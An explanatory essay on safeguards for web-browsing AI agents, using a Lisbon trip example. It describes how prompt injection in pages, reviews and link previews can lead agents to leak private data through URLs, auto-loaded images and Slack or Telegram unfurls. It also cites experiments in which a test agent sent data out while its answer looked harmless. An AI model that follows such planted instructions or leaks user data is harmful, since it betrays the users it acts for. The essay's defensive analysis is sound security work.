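# Safeguards for AI agents that open pages, follow links and act for a user, and what they cost in usefulness

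## Why opening a page or following a link carries risk

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task for a user, whereas a chatbot without tools only produces text. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes tasks ranging from sorting incoming service requests to researching a topic across several sources, summarising the findings and drafting an email to a team. Consumer products now take on longer jobs. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers always-on agents called "dots". Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user chooses to connect, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* mentions making travel arrangements as one of their jobs.

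Planning a trip shows what web access adds. Suppose a user wants a quiet hotel in Lisbon for a weekend in May. A model can describe the city's districts from its training data, but it has to open a page to find this year's prices. An agent can follow links from search results to a hotel's own site and then to the cancellation terms. It can also load images to include photographs of the room and a map in its answer. If the user connects a calendar, an email account and a travel account, the agent can check the dates against other plans and make the booking.

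When an agent opens a page or follows a link, it reads content whose author may have planted instructions for it. It also sends a request, and the address in that request may carry private data.

### What a web address gives away

Opening a URL, or web address, sends everything written in it to the site that receives the request. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives an example in which nobody does anything wrong. A user who lives in London asks ChatGPT where to find cars for sale nearby, and ChatGPT offers a link to a car-search site with the word "London" in the address. That word takes the user straight to local results, but it also reveals to the site that the visitor lives in London, or at least wants a car there. Most people would think this a fair exchange. A hotel-search link can similarly reveal the dates of the stay and the number of guests.

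The same mechanism can carry any other data that fits in a URL. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives an email address and a document title as examples, and notes that websites commonly record the URLs that visitors request. An attacker who gets an agent to request such a URL from a site the attacker controls can then read the data in the site's records. This is usually called data exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it.

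This can happen even if nothing sensitive appears in the conversation and the user never clicks on anything. Agents and the apps around them make automatic fetches, which are requests for a page or an image sent without asking the user. Loading an embedded image or preparing a link preview is enough.

### Instructions hidden in content

Prompt injection can make an agent send a user's data to a stranger, which it would otherwise have little reason to do. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in content the agent reads, meant to make it do something the user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) includes an example about holiday research, in which text hidden in a review, or in a comment on a listing, might lead the agent to recommend the wrong place or give away the user's credit card details. A bad recommendation does harm even if no data leaves, but stealing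 card details also requires an outgoing request, which gives a developer a second place to stop the theft.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Willison distinguishes prompt injection, whose victim is usually the user, from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into breaking its own rules.

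A developer can stop a database from running a visitor's text as a command by sending the text and the command separately. Language models offer no such separation, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model receives one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words, and predicts the next one. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, the request and the CV arrive in the same sequence, so the model may follow an instruction that the candidate has hidden in the CV.

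Developers label the parts of a model's input to mark which text comes from the user and which from a tool such as a browser. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), helps to explain why. They put identical passages under different labels and trained small classifiers to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which label a passage was under. When text written in the style of a user was labelled as tool output, the classifiers mostly identified it as the user's. The models were inferring the source of the text from its style. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

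Better training may not remove the problem entirely. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible as long as a model represents instructions and data in the same mathematical space and nothing outside the model enforces a separation. The proof does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and it does not rule out that another architecture might do better. Even if instructions and data were separated, false data could still misdirect an agent that follows no outside instructions, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out. For example, an agent might copy a wrong contact address from a hotel's page and send an email to the wrong person.

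Training has made these attacks much harder in practice. In June 2026 Willison described a public challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. None of their 6,000 attempts worked. In August Anthropic published the results of a test it had commissioned from an outside firm. All 720 attempts failed against three newer models, which were running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with an automatic check on their actions switched on. Willison welcomed both results but asked for more independent confirmation, and he still advised against any system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage. His caution seems right, because many failures by one group of attackers are weak evidence that the next group, which may be more skilled, will also fail.

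### Sources, sinks and the lethal trifecta

If an agent may occasionally follow a planted instruction, the developer needs to know what that instruction could cause. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) approaches this with source and sink analysis, a method from conventional software security. An attack needs both a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

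On the Lisbon trip, a hotel review written by a stranger is a source, while following a link, sending an email and paying a deposit are sinks. Reading reviews and following links are both ordinary, but there is danger when text from a source can influence what the agent does at a sink. A developer can trace such paths and put a check just before the sink. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT try to move secret information from a conversation to a third party, and that most of them fail because the model refuses. For the rest, it has built a check on outgoing requests that relies partly on an independent web index, a record of public URLs built by a crawler with no access to user conversations. When the check finds that a request would pass on something from the conversation, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks whether to send it, or blocks the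 request and has the agent try another way.

Willison's "lethal trifecta", first set out in June 2025, describes a similar risk from the point of view of the person choosing an agent's tools. An agent can leak private data if it has access to that data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. Unlike source and sink analysis, the trifecta treats private data as a separate element. This makes it easy to apply, because users can check the list before connecting another app. It is also narrower, because it covers only data theft. For example, it doesn't cover a planted instruction that makes an agent pay for the wrong hotel without leaking any private data.

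Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases by widening the third element to the ability to "change state or communicate externally", which includes payments, bookings and deletions. The rule allows an agent at most two of the three elements within a session, unless it has human supervision or another reliable check.

Removing any one element of the trifecta stops the leak, and each removal makes the agent less useful in a different way. An agent that reads only the user's calendar and messages from people the user trusts will never encounter a stranger's instructions, but it can't read hotel reviews. An agent that browses freely without access to the user's accounts can leak very little beyond the request itself. It can compare hotels but can't tell whether the user is free that weekend.

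Preventing an agent from sending data out is harder, because it cannot open a page without sending a request. Designs therefore limit outgoing requests, since blocking them all would also end browsing. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant keeps its access to the web and to the user's details, but a person must approve every reservation or deposit, and the assistant may visit only URLs that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has constructed itself. As a result, it can no longer put the user's dates into a search URL and go straight to the results.

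Splitting a task into stages restores some of the usefulness that these restrictions remove. Meta describes an agent that starts on the open web with no private data, then loses its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems, and cannot switch back. For the trip, the agent would collect hotel options first, then disconnect and check them against the calendar. Someone would still need to approve the booking.

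Willison lists products in which researchers found data leaks of this kind between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Users who combine tools from several vendors don't get such fixes, because no single vendor controls the combination.

### Planning for an agent that is sometimes deceived

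Preventing a page from manipulating an agent and limiting the effect of manipulation require different safeguards. For example, blocking an agent from sending data out does not help a user whose agent has been manipulated into recommending a bad hotel. Training a model to ignore planted instructions and filtering what it reads are meant to prevent manipulation, while spending caps, restricted accounts and checks on outgoing requests are meant to limit its effect.

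OpenAI argues that the second aim deserves weight because attacks have changed. The most effective ones now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, more than blunt commands. One attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, looked like routine office correspondence and worked half the time in testing. Detecting such a message is the same problem as detecting a lie, and a filter often has less context than a person would.

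OpenAI compares an agent with a customer service worker. A company lets its support staff give out refunds and gift cards, knowing that some customers will falsely claim a refund never arrived or resort to threats. It gives staff rules to follow but does not rely on their judgement alone. Its software flags messages that look like phishing and caps how much staff can refund to any one customer, which limits the loss if a worker is deceived.

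Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a Google demonstration of nearly this situation. A customer with a $149 order tells a refund agent to pay out $10,000. An instruction to the agent forbidding excessive refunds would be weak protection, since prompt injection can override it. Google puts the transaction limit in a separate program between the agent and the payment records, so the limit applies even if prompt injection changes the model's behavior.

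David C likewise advises developers to assume that an attacker might gain direct use of every tool the agent has, and to rely mainly on fixed rules outside the model to constrain it. Díaz and colleagues want both kinds of protection, because fixed rules take little account of context. Sending an email after reading a document may be what the user asked for, or it may be part of a theft. Their objection is fair, but a finding from late August 2026 supports the emphasis on fixed rules. Less than three weeks after Willison had written about Anthropic's 720 failed attacks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to run hostile code through the same product, with a claimed success rate of 80%. The model had not followed any planted instruction, so resistance to prompt injection was irrelevant. Rehberger recommended running such agents in an isolated environment with restricted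 network access, and Willison endorsed this.

Limits and filters make an agent less useful when they block something it could otherwise do or interrupt the user. Díaz and colleagues give an example of a rule that does both. It blocks any purchase above $500 and requires a confirmation, a pause in which the user must approve the action, for purchases between $100 and $500. Under that rule, even though neither purchase is dangerous, the traveller to Lisbon has to buy a $600 flight by hand, and a $300 hotel booking waits until they next look at their phone.

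False alarms and limits on what an agent can do can also make a safeguard less effective. OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms train people to click through warnings without thinking, a habit known as approval fatigue. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), controls that interfere with legitimate tasks can push employees towards unsupervised tools.

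## Deciding which addresses an agent may open without asking

An agent planning a weekend in Lisbon may open dozens of pages, and few people would keep using it if it asked for permission each time. Its developer therefore has to decide which addresses it can open on its own. One policy allows any address. Stricter policies allow only addresses on a list of trusted sites, only addresses that are already public, or only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation.

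An agent is most useful when it can open any address without asking, but a planted instruction can then make it send private data to any site. Allowing this is therefore reasonable only if the agent has no private data.

Anthropic gives similar advice even for a tool with tighter rules. In June 2026, *Web fetch tool*, its guide for developers who want Claude models to read web pages, recommended using the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Few consumer assistants meet that condition, because much of their usefulness comes from what they know about the user.

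### Lists of trusted sites

A list of trusted sites is easy to explain and enforce. It works well for an agent with a narrow job, such as answering employees' questions from a company's own manuals. Anthropic lets developers give Claude's fetch tool either a list of allowed sites or a list of blocked ones. An entry can cover a whole site or just one section of it.

OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of well-known sites in ChatGPT. First, many legitimate websites support redirects, which forward a visitor from one address to another. A request can start at a trusted site and end at one the attacker controls, and checking only the first address will miss this. Second, people visit far more websites than such a list would include, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings about harmless sites and lead to approval fatigue.

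Developers can deal with redirects by checking the destination as well as the original link. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents, has done this since 20 October. An address that the agent reaches through a redirect must pass both the organisation's list of sites and the list set for that agent. The drawback is that a legitimate link fails if it forwards to a site nobody thought to list.

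False alarms are harder to avoid. A developer cannot list every small guesthouse in Lisbon, and must trust the security of each site added. For a general assistant, false alarms seem the stronger of OpenAI's two objections, because better engineering would not remove them.

Lists of trusted sites can also fail through simple mistakes. Sonatype's *CVE 2026 24052* describes one in Claude Code, which compared site names too loosely. An attacker could have registered a name that passed as a trusted one, and Claude Code might then have sent requests to the attacker's site without the user's consent. Version 1.0.111 fixed the error. Anthropic also warns developers that a hostile site's name can look the same as a trusted one if it uses identical-looking letters from another alphabet. It advises using only basic Latin characters in lists where possible and auditing the lists regularly.

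### Addresses that are already public

OpenAI chose to check individual addresses instead of whole sites. If a URL already exists publicly, independently of any user's conversation, it is much less likely to contain that user's private data. The check that OpenAI described in January 2026 applies this idea in four steps:

1. A crawler scans public web pages, much as a search engine does, and adds the URLs it finds to OpenAI's independent web index.
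2. When an agent is about to open a URL automatically, the system looks for that exact URL in the crawler's record. Finding other pages from the same site is not enough.
3. If the URL is there, the agent opens it without asking.
4. If it isn't, the system either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning, and the address opens only if the user decides to go ahead.

The crawler must be separate from user conversations, because if its record included addresses that ChatGPT had opened for users, a URL containing someone's booking number could count as public. Exact matching also resolves much of the concern about redirects. To send private data through a trusted site's redirect, an agent would normally have to request an address containing that data, which the crawler would not have seen.

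OpenAI claims one guarantee for this check, which is that it prevents the agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself when it fetches something. The word "quietly" matters, because a user who sees the warning can still choose to send the data. OpenAI also lists four things that the check does not guarantee:

- that the content of a page is trustworthy
- that a site won't try to manipulate the user through social engineering
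- that a page contains no misleading or harmful instructions
- that browsing is safe in every other sense

A hotel's page can therefore pass the check and still advertise a false price or contain a prompt injection. OpenAI treats the check as one layer of protection alongside model training, monitoring and continued testing by people who try to break it.

Even the guarantee about URLs has limits, because a public address can still reveal something about the person who opens it. The car-search site in OpenAI's London example probably has a public page for the city. If the crawler has recorded that page, ChatGPT can open it automatically, and the check does not prevent that small disclosure.

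OpenAI discusses a more serious version of this problem in a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. According to Johann Rehberger's review on his blog Embrace The Red, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI acknowledges that an attacker may still learn something from which public addresses an agent opens. The check controls what each address contains, but it does not hide which ones the agent chooses. Rehberger thinks small leaks remain fairly easy, although attacks have become more complex. A small leak can matter if the secret is a yes or no, such as whether the user is looking for a new job.

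Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address repeatedly within one session, or having it reuse a stored copy of the page for a few minutes. Either would reduce what an attacker could learn but wouldn't stop such leaks entirely. These limits seem to make the agent only slightly less useful. For example, an agent that rechecked a hotel's price might see one that was a few minutes old.

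A check also protects only the products that use it. Embrace The Red recounts that OpenAI introduced an early version in December 2023 without explaining how it decided which URLs were safe. Rehberger later found ways around it, and found that parts of ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps lacked it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, but Rehberger still sees a risk that some of the company's developers won't know about it. By March 2026 OpenAI was calling the check Safe Url and applying it to pages and bookmarks in Atlas, its browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature for longer investigations. Including searches makes sense because a search query can carry private data too.

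OpenAI's two descriptions of the check differ slightly. In the January post, any URL missing from the index counts as unverified. In the March post, OpenAI describes Safe Url as detecting when information from the conversation would reach a third party. A new page whose address contains nothing about the user would fail the January check but might not trigger the March one. The difference affects how often users see unnecessary warnings, which OpenAI doesn't quantify in either post.

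Google applies a related rule to the AI agent in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a fixed check that restricts URLs written by the model to known, public ones. Parker does not say how Chrome decides that an address is known, or what the agent does when an address fails the check.

The rule also covers less than OpenAI's, because a browser agent often moves by clicking a link or submitting a form, and the website then supplies the address instead of the model. Chrome has a separate control for some of these moves, based on the origin (the protocol, site name and port that browsers use to keep websites apart). Before the agent goes to a new origin, a second model checks whether that origin is relevant to the user's task. Chrome applies the same check when a page automatically redirects the browser to a new origin.

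### Addresses already in the conversation

Under Anthropic's June 2026 guide, Claude could fetch only URLs that had already appeared in a user's message, a result from one of the developer's own tools, or the results of an earlier web search or fetch. It could open a hotel page that a search had returned, for example, but it could not add the user's dates to the address, because the resulting URL would not have appeared before. This approach needs no record of the public web.

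Software can enforce this rule by comparing text, so no model has to judge whether a request looks suspicious. A small company can adopt it without running a crawler. The rule also works well for new pages, because the agent can open a page as soon as a search finds it or the user pastes its address.

Its weakness is that an address may be in the conversation because an attacker put it there. When the tool appeared in September 2025, Willison (2025) had hoped it would open only addresses from the user's own prompts, and was disappointed that it also accepted addresses from other sources. His preferred rule would have been safer but much less convenient. An agent following it could search for hotels but couldn't open any of the results unless the user copied the addresses into a message.

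Anthropic's fetch tool also rejects any address longer than 250 characters. This restricts how much data a single request could carry, but it also blocks some legitimate addresses. The number of pages Claude can fetch is uncapped by default, but developers can set a cap, and Anthropic recommends considering one where data exfiltration is a concern. A cap limits how much data could leak across many requests, but it may also cut a long research task short.

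### The removal of link following in Claude's chat app

In July 2026 a researcher, Ayush Paul, showed that one of the permitted sources of addresses, links inside pages already fetched, was unsafe. Claude's chat app has access to private memories of earlier conversations, and its fetch tool could open such links (Willison, 2026, *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*). Claude could not write private data into an address, but its choice of links on a hostile page could reveal what it knew. In Paul's demonstration, the hostile site obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

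Anthropic told Paul it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no reward for the report. It fixed the problem by removing Claude's ability to follow links inside fetched pages. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* describes the fix the same way.

This is the clearest case in which a developer took a useful ability away from an agent to make it safer. People normally use the web by following links. On the Lisbon trip, a hotel's home page might link to its cancellation terms, but after the change Claude could no longer follow that link. It would have to find the terms through a separate search, or the user would have to paste the address. A newspaper's front page and the contents page of an online manual also become much less useful to an agent that cannot open the pages they list.

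Anthropic could have chosen a milder fix, such as letting Claude follow only links that an independent crawler had already recorded. This would have preserved much ordinary browsing, but it would have required an index and would not have stopped the small leaks that OpenAI acknowledges in its paper. Removing the ability was defensible for an app that remembers personal details about its users, since Paul had shown that the leak was practical.

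The removal does not appear to extend to Anthropic's products for developers. In November 2026 Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of the guide to the fetch tool, still listed earlier fetch results among the sources that Claude may use by default. Anthropic added a version of the conversation rule to Claude Managed Agents on 7 October, nearly three months after Paul's finding became public, and that version also explicitly permits links from pages fetched earlier in the session.

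Anthropic does not explain the difference in these documents. One plausible reason is that developers decide what private data an agent can see. An agent that researches public prices and knows nothing about its user can follow links at little risk, and would be much less useful if it could not. But a developer who connects the same tool to customer records should not assume that the July fix applies.

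Developers can now tighten the rule with a setting in Anthropic's fetch tool that turns off any of the permitted sources of addresses. For example, they can exclude links from fetched pages but keep those from search results, which gives the fetch tool roughly the same rule as the chat app. They can also exclude results from particular tools they supply. By default, an address in such a result is permitted even if the tool is only repeating something Claude wrote, which weakens the rule against constructed addresses. Anthropic's guide shows how to exclude a tool that runs code written by Claude.

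The fetch tool also refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or an access key, unless the key appears in the user's message or the developer's instructions. This protects against an especially damaging kind of leak, but not against leaks of a home city or an employer's name, which look like ordinary words.

Managed Agents is stricter about some sources. According to Anthropic, appearing in an attached document or in the output of most other tools does not make an address one the agent may fetch. A user who attaches an itinerary with hotel links would therefore have to paste a link into a message before the agent could fetch it. This is a small inconvenience, but it prevents a stranger's document from adding addresses to the permitted set.

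### Five addresses from one trip

The table compares these rules on one task. The agent planning the Lisbon weekend needs to open five pages: a news article about a rail strike, a page of hotel search results with the user's dates in the address, a hotel link that the user has pasted, a revised train timetable published an hour ago, and a page on a guesthouse's site that does not allow cataloguing. "Not settled" means that the published rule does not determine what happens.

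| Address | ChatGPT, under OpenAI's index check | Claude's chat app since July 2026, as Willison describes it | Anthropic's developer tool, with default settings | Chrome's agent, as Parker describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article found through a search | Opens if the crawler has recorded the address | Opens | Opens | Opens if the address is known and public and the site is relevant to the task |
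| Hotel search results, with the user's dates added by the agent | Almost certainly not in the index, so the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning | Does not open | Does not open | Does not open unless the address is known and public; reaching the page through the site's own form is not settled |
| Hotel link that the user pasted | Not settled by the January post; probably opens | Opens | Opens | Not settled |
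| Timetable published an hour ago | Another site or a warning until the crawler records the address | Opens if a search returns it or the user pastes it | Opens if it appears in a search result, a fetched page or a message | Not settled |
| Guesthouse page on a site that refuses cataloguing | The user must confirm | Not settled | Does not open if the site's robots.txt file forbids it; otherwise opens if the address came from a permitted source | Not settled |

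The page of hotel search results shows most clearly how these rules make the agent less useful. Every rule in the table normally stops the agent from constructing that address, even though the hotel needs the dates in it. None of the rules distinguishes a useful disclosure from a harmful one. ChatGPT can show the user the address and let them decide, which interrupts them but still allows the search. Claude's fetch tool only retrieves pages, so the user has to run the search and paste the resulting address, or accept a general page without prices for those dates.

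An agent that controls a browser may also be able to get the results by typing the dates into the hotel's own form, in which case the website produces the address. The hotel receives the same information either way. A rule about addresses that the model writes therefore cannot protect everything the agent might send to a website, so Chrome needs its separate limits on which sites the agent may interact with.

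A pasted link is easier to decide on, because the user has chosen the address. Embrace The Red reports Rehberger's understanding that ChatGPT treats a URL in a user's message as safe for the rest of the chat session. This is a sensible rule for preventing leaks, because the agent adds nothing to an address that the user supplied in full. But it does not make the page trustworthy, since the user may have copied the link from a stranger's email. In Chrome, the public-address check applies only to URLs that the model generates, so a pasted link seems to fall outside it, but Parker does not discuss this case.

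Whether the agent may open the new timetable depends on how it finds the page. OpenAI's crawler may take some time to record the address, and OpenAI does not specify how long. During a rail strike, that delay would affect the page the traveller most needs. Anthropic's rule allows the page as soon as a search returns it. If the railway's home page links to the timetable before any search engine has found it, the developer tool can follow the link but the chat app can't. The July change is therefore most inconvenient for very recent information.

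The guesthouse's page raises a different problem, because its owner has asked OpenAI not to catalogue the site for search results. ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to such a site, including links that reveal nothing about the user. It asks because OpenAI has no record of the site's pages, which is not evidence that the link is dangerous. If many small hotels refuse cataloguing, a user comparing them could see a long series of nearly meaningless warnings. OpenAI rejected lists of trusted sites because of this same problem.

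Anthropic's developer tool is stricter about a website's refusal. It won't fetch a page if the site's owner forbids this in robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated programs should leave alone. Some owners may forbid cataloguing but allow visits on behalf of a particular user, so the guesthouse's page might still open. If it doesn't, the user can't override the refusal by pasting the link and has to open the page themselves.

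OpenAI's check seems best suited to a general assistant whose developer has a large index, because the agent can follow established links and the user can still choose to open the rest. A developer without an index can use Anthropic's rule, but should exclude links from fetched pages if the agent has access to private data. A list of trusted sites is still a good choice for an agent that needs only a few sites, if the developer also checks where redirects lead. These judgements are based on the designs, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives figures in these documents for how many harmless pages its rule blocks or how many tasks fail as a result.

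## Images, link previews and other requests made in the background

An agent opens a page by using a tool, and a developer can put a check in front of that tool. But an image in an answer loads without the agent using a tool or the user clicking anything. The model includes the image's address in its text, and the app displaying the answer fetches the image, as a browser does when it loads a web page.

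The user may also see no sign of the request. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* includes a demonstration in which no picture appeared in the chat, yet the request carried a secret access key to an outside server. On the Lisbon trip, a hostile review could cause the app to send the user's travel dates to a stranger while showing ordinary-looking advice about hotels.

### How developers closed the image leak

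Johann Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2023. Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat, its search assistant, with a content security policy, which tells the browser which sites a page may load content from. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, the policy still allowed images from four Bing addresses so that the assistant could show pictures it had created. In 2026 Embrace The Red dated the fix to May 2023, but according to Rehberger's post at the time, Microsoft told him about it on 15 June.

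The browser enforces such a policy whatever the model outputs. Microsoft (2025) later called such fixed rules deterministic and said it prefers them to probabilistic defences, which only make an attack less likely.

Anthropic chose a different fix for Claude in July 2023, within two weeks of a report from Rehberger. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* says that Claude stopped loading images automatically and offered a "Show Image" button instead. Users can still load any image with a click, but they have to decide before they've seen it and may not recognise private data in its address.

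It took OpenAI until December 2023 to make ChatGPT's web app check with an OpenAI server that each image was safe before loading it. Willison (2023) called this "half-baked", partly because it did not block all outside images. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that small amounts of data could still leak slowly. Rehberger suggested allowing only one image per answer, or at most a few, which would have affected most users very little. The index check, which OpenAI added around August 2025, stopped the attacks that Rehberger had demonstrated publicly.

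### Why one app can lack another app's safeguard

OpenAI's 2023 check required each app to ask the server about images, and OpenAI had not added that step to the iPhone app. Rehberger recommended running the check on the server, where it would cover every app, and guessed that OpenAI had avoided this so that answers could appear on screen as the model wrote them.

Protections can also differ between features of the same product. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that Google's Gemini assistant had protections against leaks through images, but these did not cover its browsing tool. A prompt injection could therefore make that tool send the user's saved information and location to an attacker. Google has since fixed this.

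Companies may also disagree with researchers about what needs fixing. Microsoft says that after Rehberger's report it looked for variants of the problem as well as the reported case. Yet in November 2025 it declined to class Checkmarx's finding in Copilot Chat as a vulnerability, saying that the attack needed several non-default actions by the user, did not work reliably and came with warnings. It also said it expects users to review and trust the code they run, which suggests the product was Copilot's coding assistant. These are reasons to think the leak unlikely, but weaker reasons to leave image loading on, since a programmer seldom needs pictures from unknown sites in a coding chat.

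### What users lose when an app restricts images

The simplest policy, which Google described for Gemini in June 2025, is to show no images from the web. A traveller comparing hotels would get names and prices but would have to open each hotel's page to see the rooms. Data can still leak if the user clicks a link that contains it. Checkmarx reported this to Google, which closed the report in October 2025 and called a fix infeasible. Google removes links that its Safe Browsing service flags as dangerous, but Checkmarx points out that an attacker can set up a new site that the service has not yet flagged.

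A list of approved image sites lets an assistant still show some images, but how well it protects data depends on what else those sites allow people to do. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack that used images to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot even though the product had such a list. In January 2026 Willison reported a similar failure in Superhuman, an email assistant whose policy allowed images from a large Google site where outsiders can also collect data. Until Superhuman fixed the policy, an attacker could obtain the contents of dozens of emails, including financial, legal and medical ones.

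Another option is to fetch images through a proxy, a server that requests them on the user's behalf. GitHub, which hosts software projects, does this for pictures in project documents. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* explains that GitHub replaces each outside address with a signed address of its own, and the proxy fetches only images with a valid signature. The pictures still appear, so readers lose almost nothing. But a researcher at Legit Security found a way to leak private code and access keys from GitHub's Copilot Chat despite the proxy. According to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, GitHub responded by turning off images in Copilot Chat completely.

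OpenAI's index check lets public images load automatically, so ChatGPT can show a hotel's published photographs. It works less well for images made for one user. For example, a map of the route from the user's hotel to a restaurant may need a URL that names both places, and the crawler is unlikely to have recorded that URL.

Allowing only public images seems the best compromise for a travel assistant, because its users want photographs. GitHub's stricter choice makes sense for an assistant that reads private code or email, which has more to leak and less need for images from the web.

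### Link previews in messaging apps

People also use agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram, where the agent's developer does not control how answers appear. These apps often fetch a link as soon as someone posts it, to show a title, a description and a small picture. Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* says previews are meant to add context to a conversation and that Slack itself visits the page. By default, Slack previews all links in messages from users and apps.

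A link preview makes the same type of request as a click. Willison (2024) explained in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that if a prompt injection makes an agent post a link containing private data, the preview can send out that data before anyone clicks the link. Even if the developer has checked every page the agent opens and every image in its own app, those checks don't cover the request Slack makes to preview a link.

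Turning off previews for the agent's messages closes this route. In Slack, a developer can do this by setting "unfurl_links" and "unfurl_media" to false. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram. Setting "linkPreview" to false in OpenClaw's Telegram configuration stopped the leak.

Turning off link previews removes a thumbnail and a short description, and the agent can include the description in its message. Few safeguards reduce usefulness so little, although clicking a hostile link would still send the data. PromptArmor, a security company, wants messaging apps to offer the setting for individual chats, so that a user could turn previews off in the chat with the agent and keep them in chats with friends.

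### The Silent Egress experiments

Previews can also bring a prompt injection to the agent. Some agents automatically fetch the title, description and text of a link mentioned in a conversation and add them to the model's input. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested previews containing hostile instructions. In their experiments, the preview delivered the instructions to the agent, which then used its web tool to send data out.

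The researchers, who work at eBay, ran the tests entirely on local machines with invented data. Their agent used a small, 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, and the user always asked it to summarize a page. They put the instructions in four different parts of the page, with and without redirects, and tried to get the data in either one request or several. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

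The agent sent at least one request to the researchers' collection server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). The paper's abstract gives this probability as about 0.89. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's written answer looked harmless. A filter that checked only the answer would have missed these leaks, although Lan and colleagues did not test one. Turning off previews would probably not have helped much, because the agent would still have needed to read the page to write the summary the user had asked for.

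Lan and colleagues then tried several defences against one version of the attack that had succeeded every time. They ran each defence 30 times.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Labels marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and labels together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
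| List of allowed sites | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The warnings and labels work only if the model follows them, and in more than half of the runs it did not. With the list of allowed sites, the agent still tried to send data in all 30 runs, but the list blocked every attempt.

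This is good evidence for controlling outgoing requests but weaker evidence for lists in particular. The list had only four sites, and the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's site that was not among them, so a perfect score was almost certain. The test did not address OpenAI's objections about redirects and false alarms. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might send data through a trusted site, and recommend checking redirects as well.

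With the last two filters, attempts fell to 23.3% and then to zero. These results are harder to interpret, because a filter that examines a finished request should not affect how often the agent tries to send one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when such monitoring is active, but they don't explain how the monitoring would influence it.

Lan and colleagues measured the 88.1% figure under conditions they describe as favourable to the attacker. They placed the secret directly in the model's input and gave the agent only minimal instructions, so the figure is not an estimate of the risk in current products. They argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions more reliably. The thousands of failed attempts against Claude models in 2026 are evidence against this. The case for network controls holds whether or not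 larger models are more vulnerable.

### Generated apps that ask before connecting

Some assistants can write a small app and run it beside the conversation. With Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and code, the traveller could turn the Lisbon plan into an interactive page with a map and live exchange rates. The page would have to contact other sites for the map and the rates, and the same connections could be used to send the traveller's plans to someone else.

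OpenAI at first let Python code in Canvas contact any site that accepted its requests, once the user had clicked through a general warning, as Willison (2024) found in *ChatGPT Canvas can make API requests now, but it’s complicated*. Apps in Artifacts, a similar feature of Claude, could not make outside requests at all. This access let Canvas fetch live exchange rates, but Willison saw that it also created a new way to steal data.

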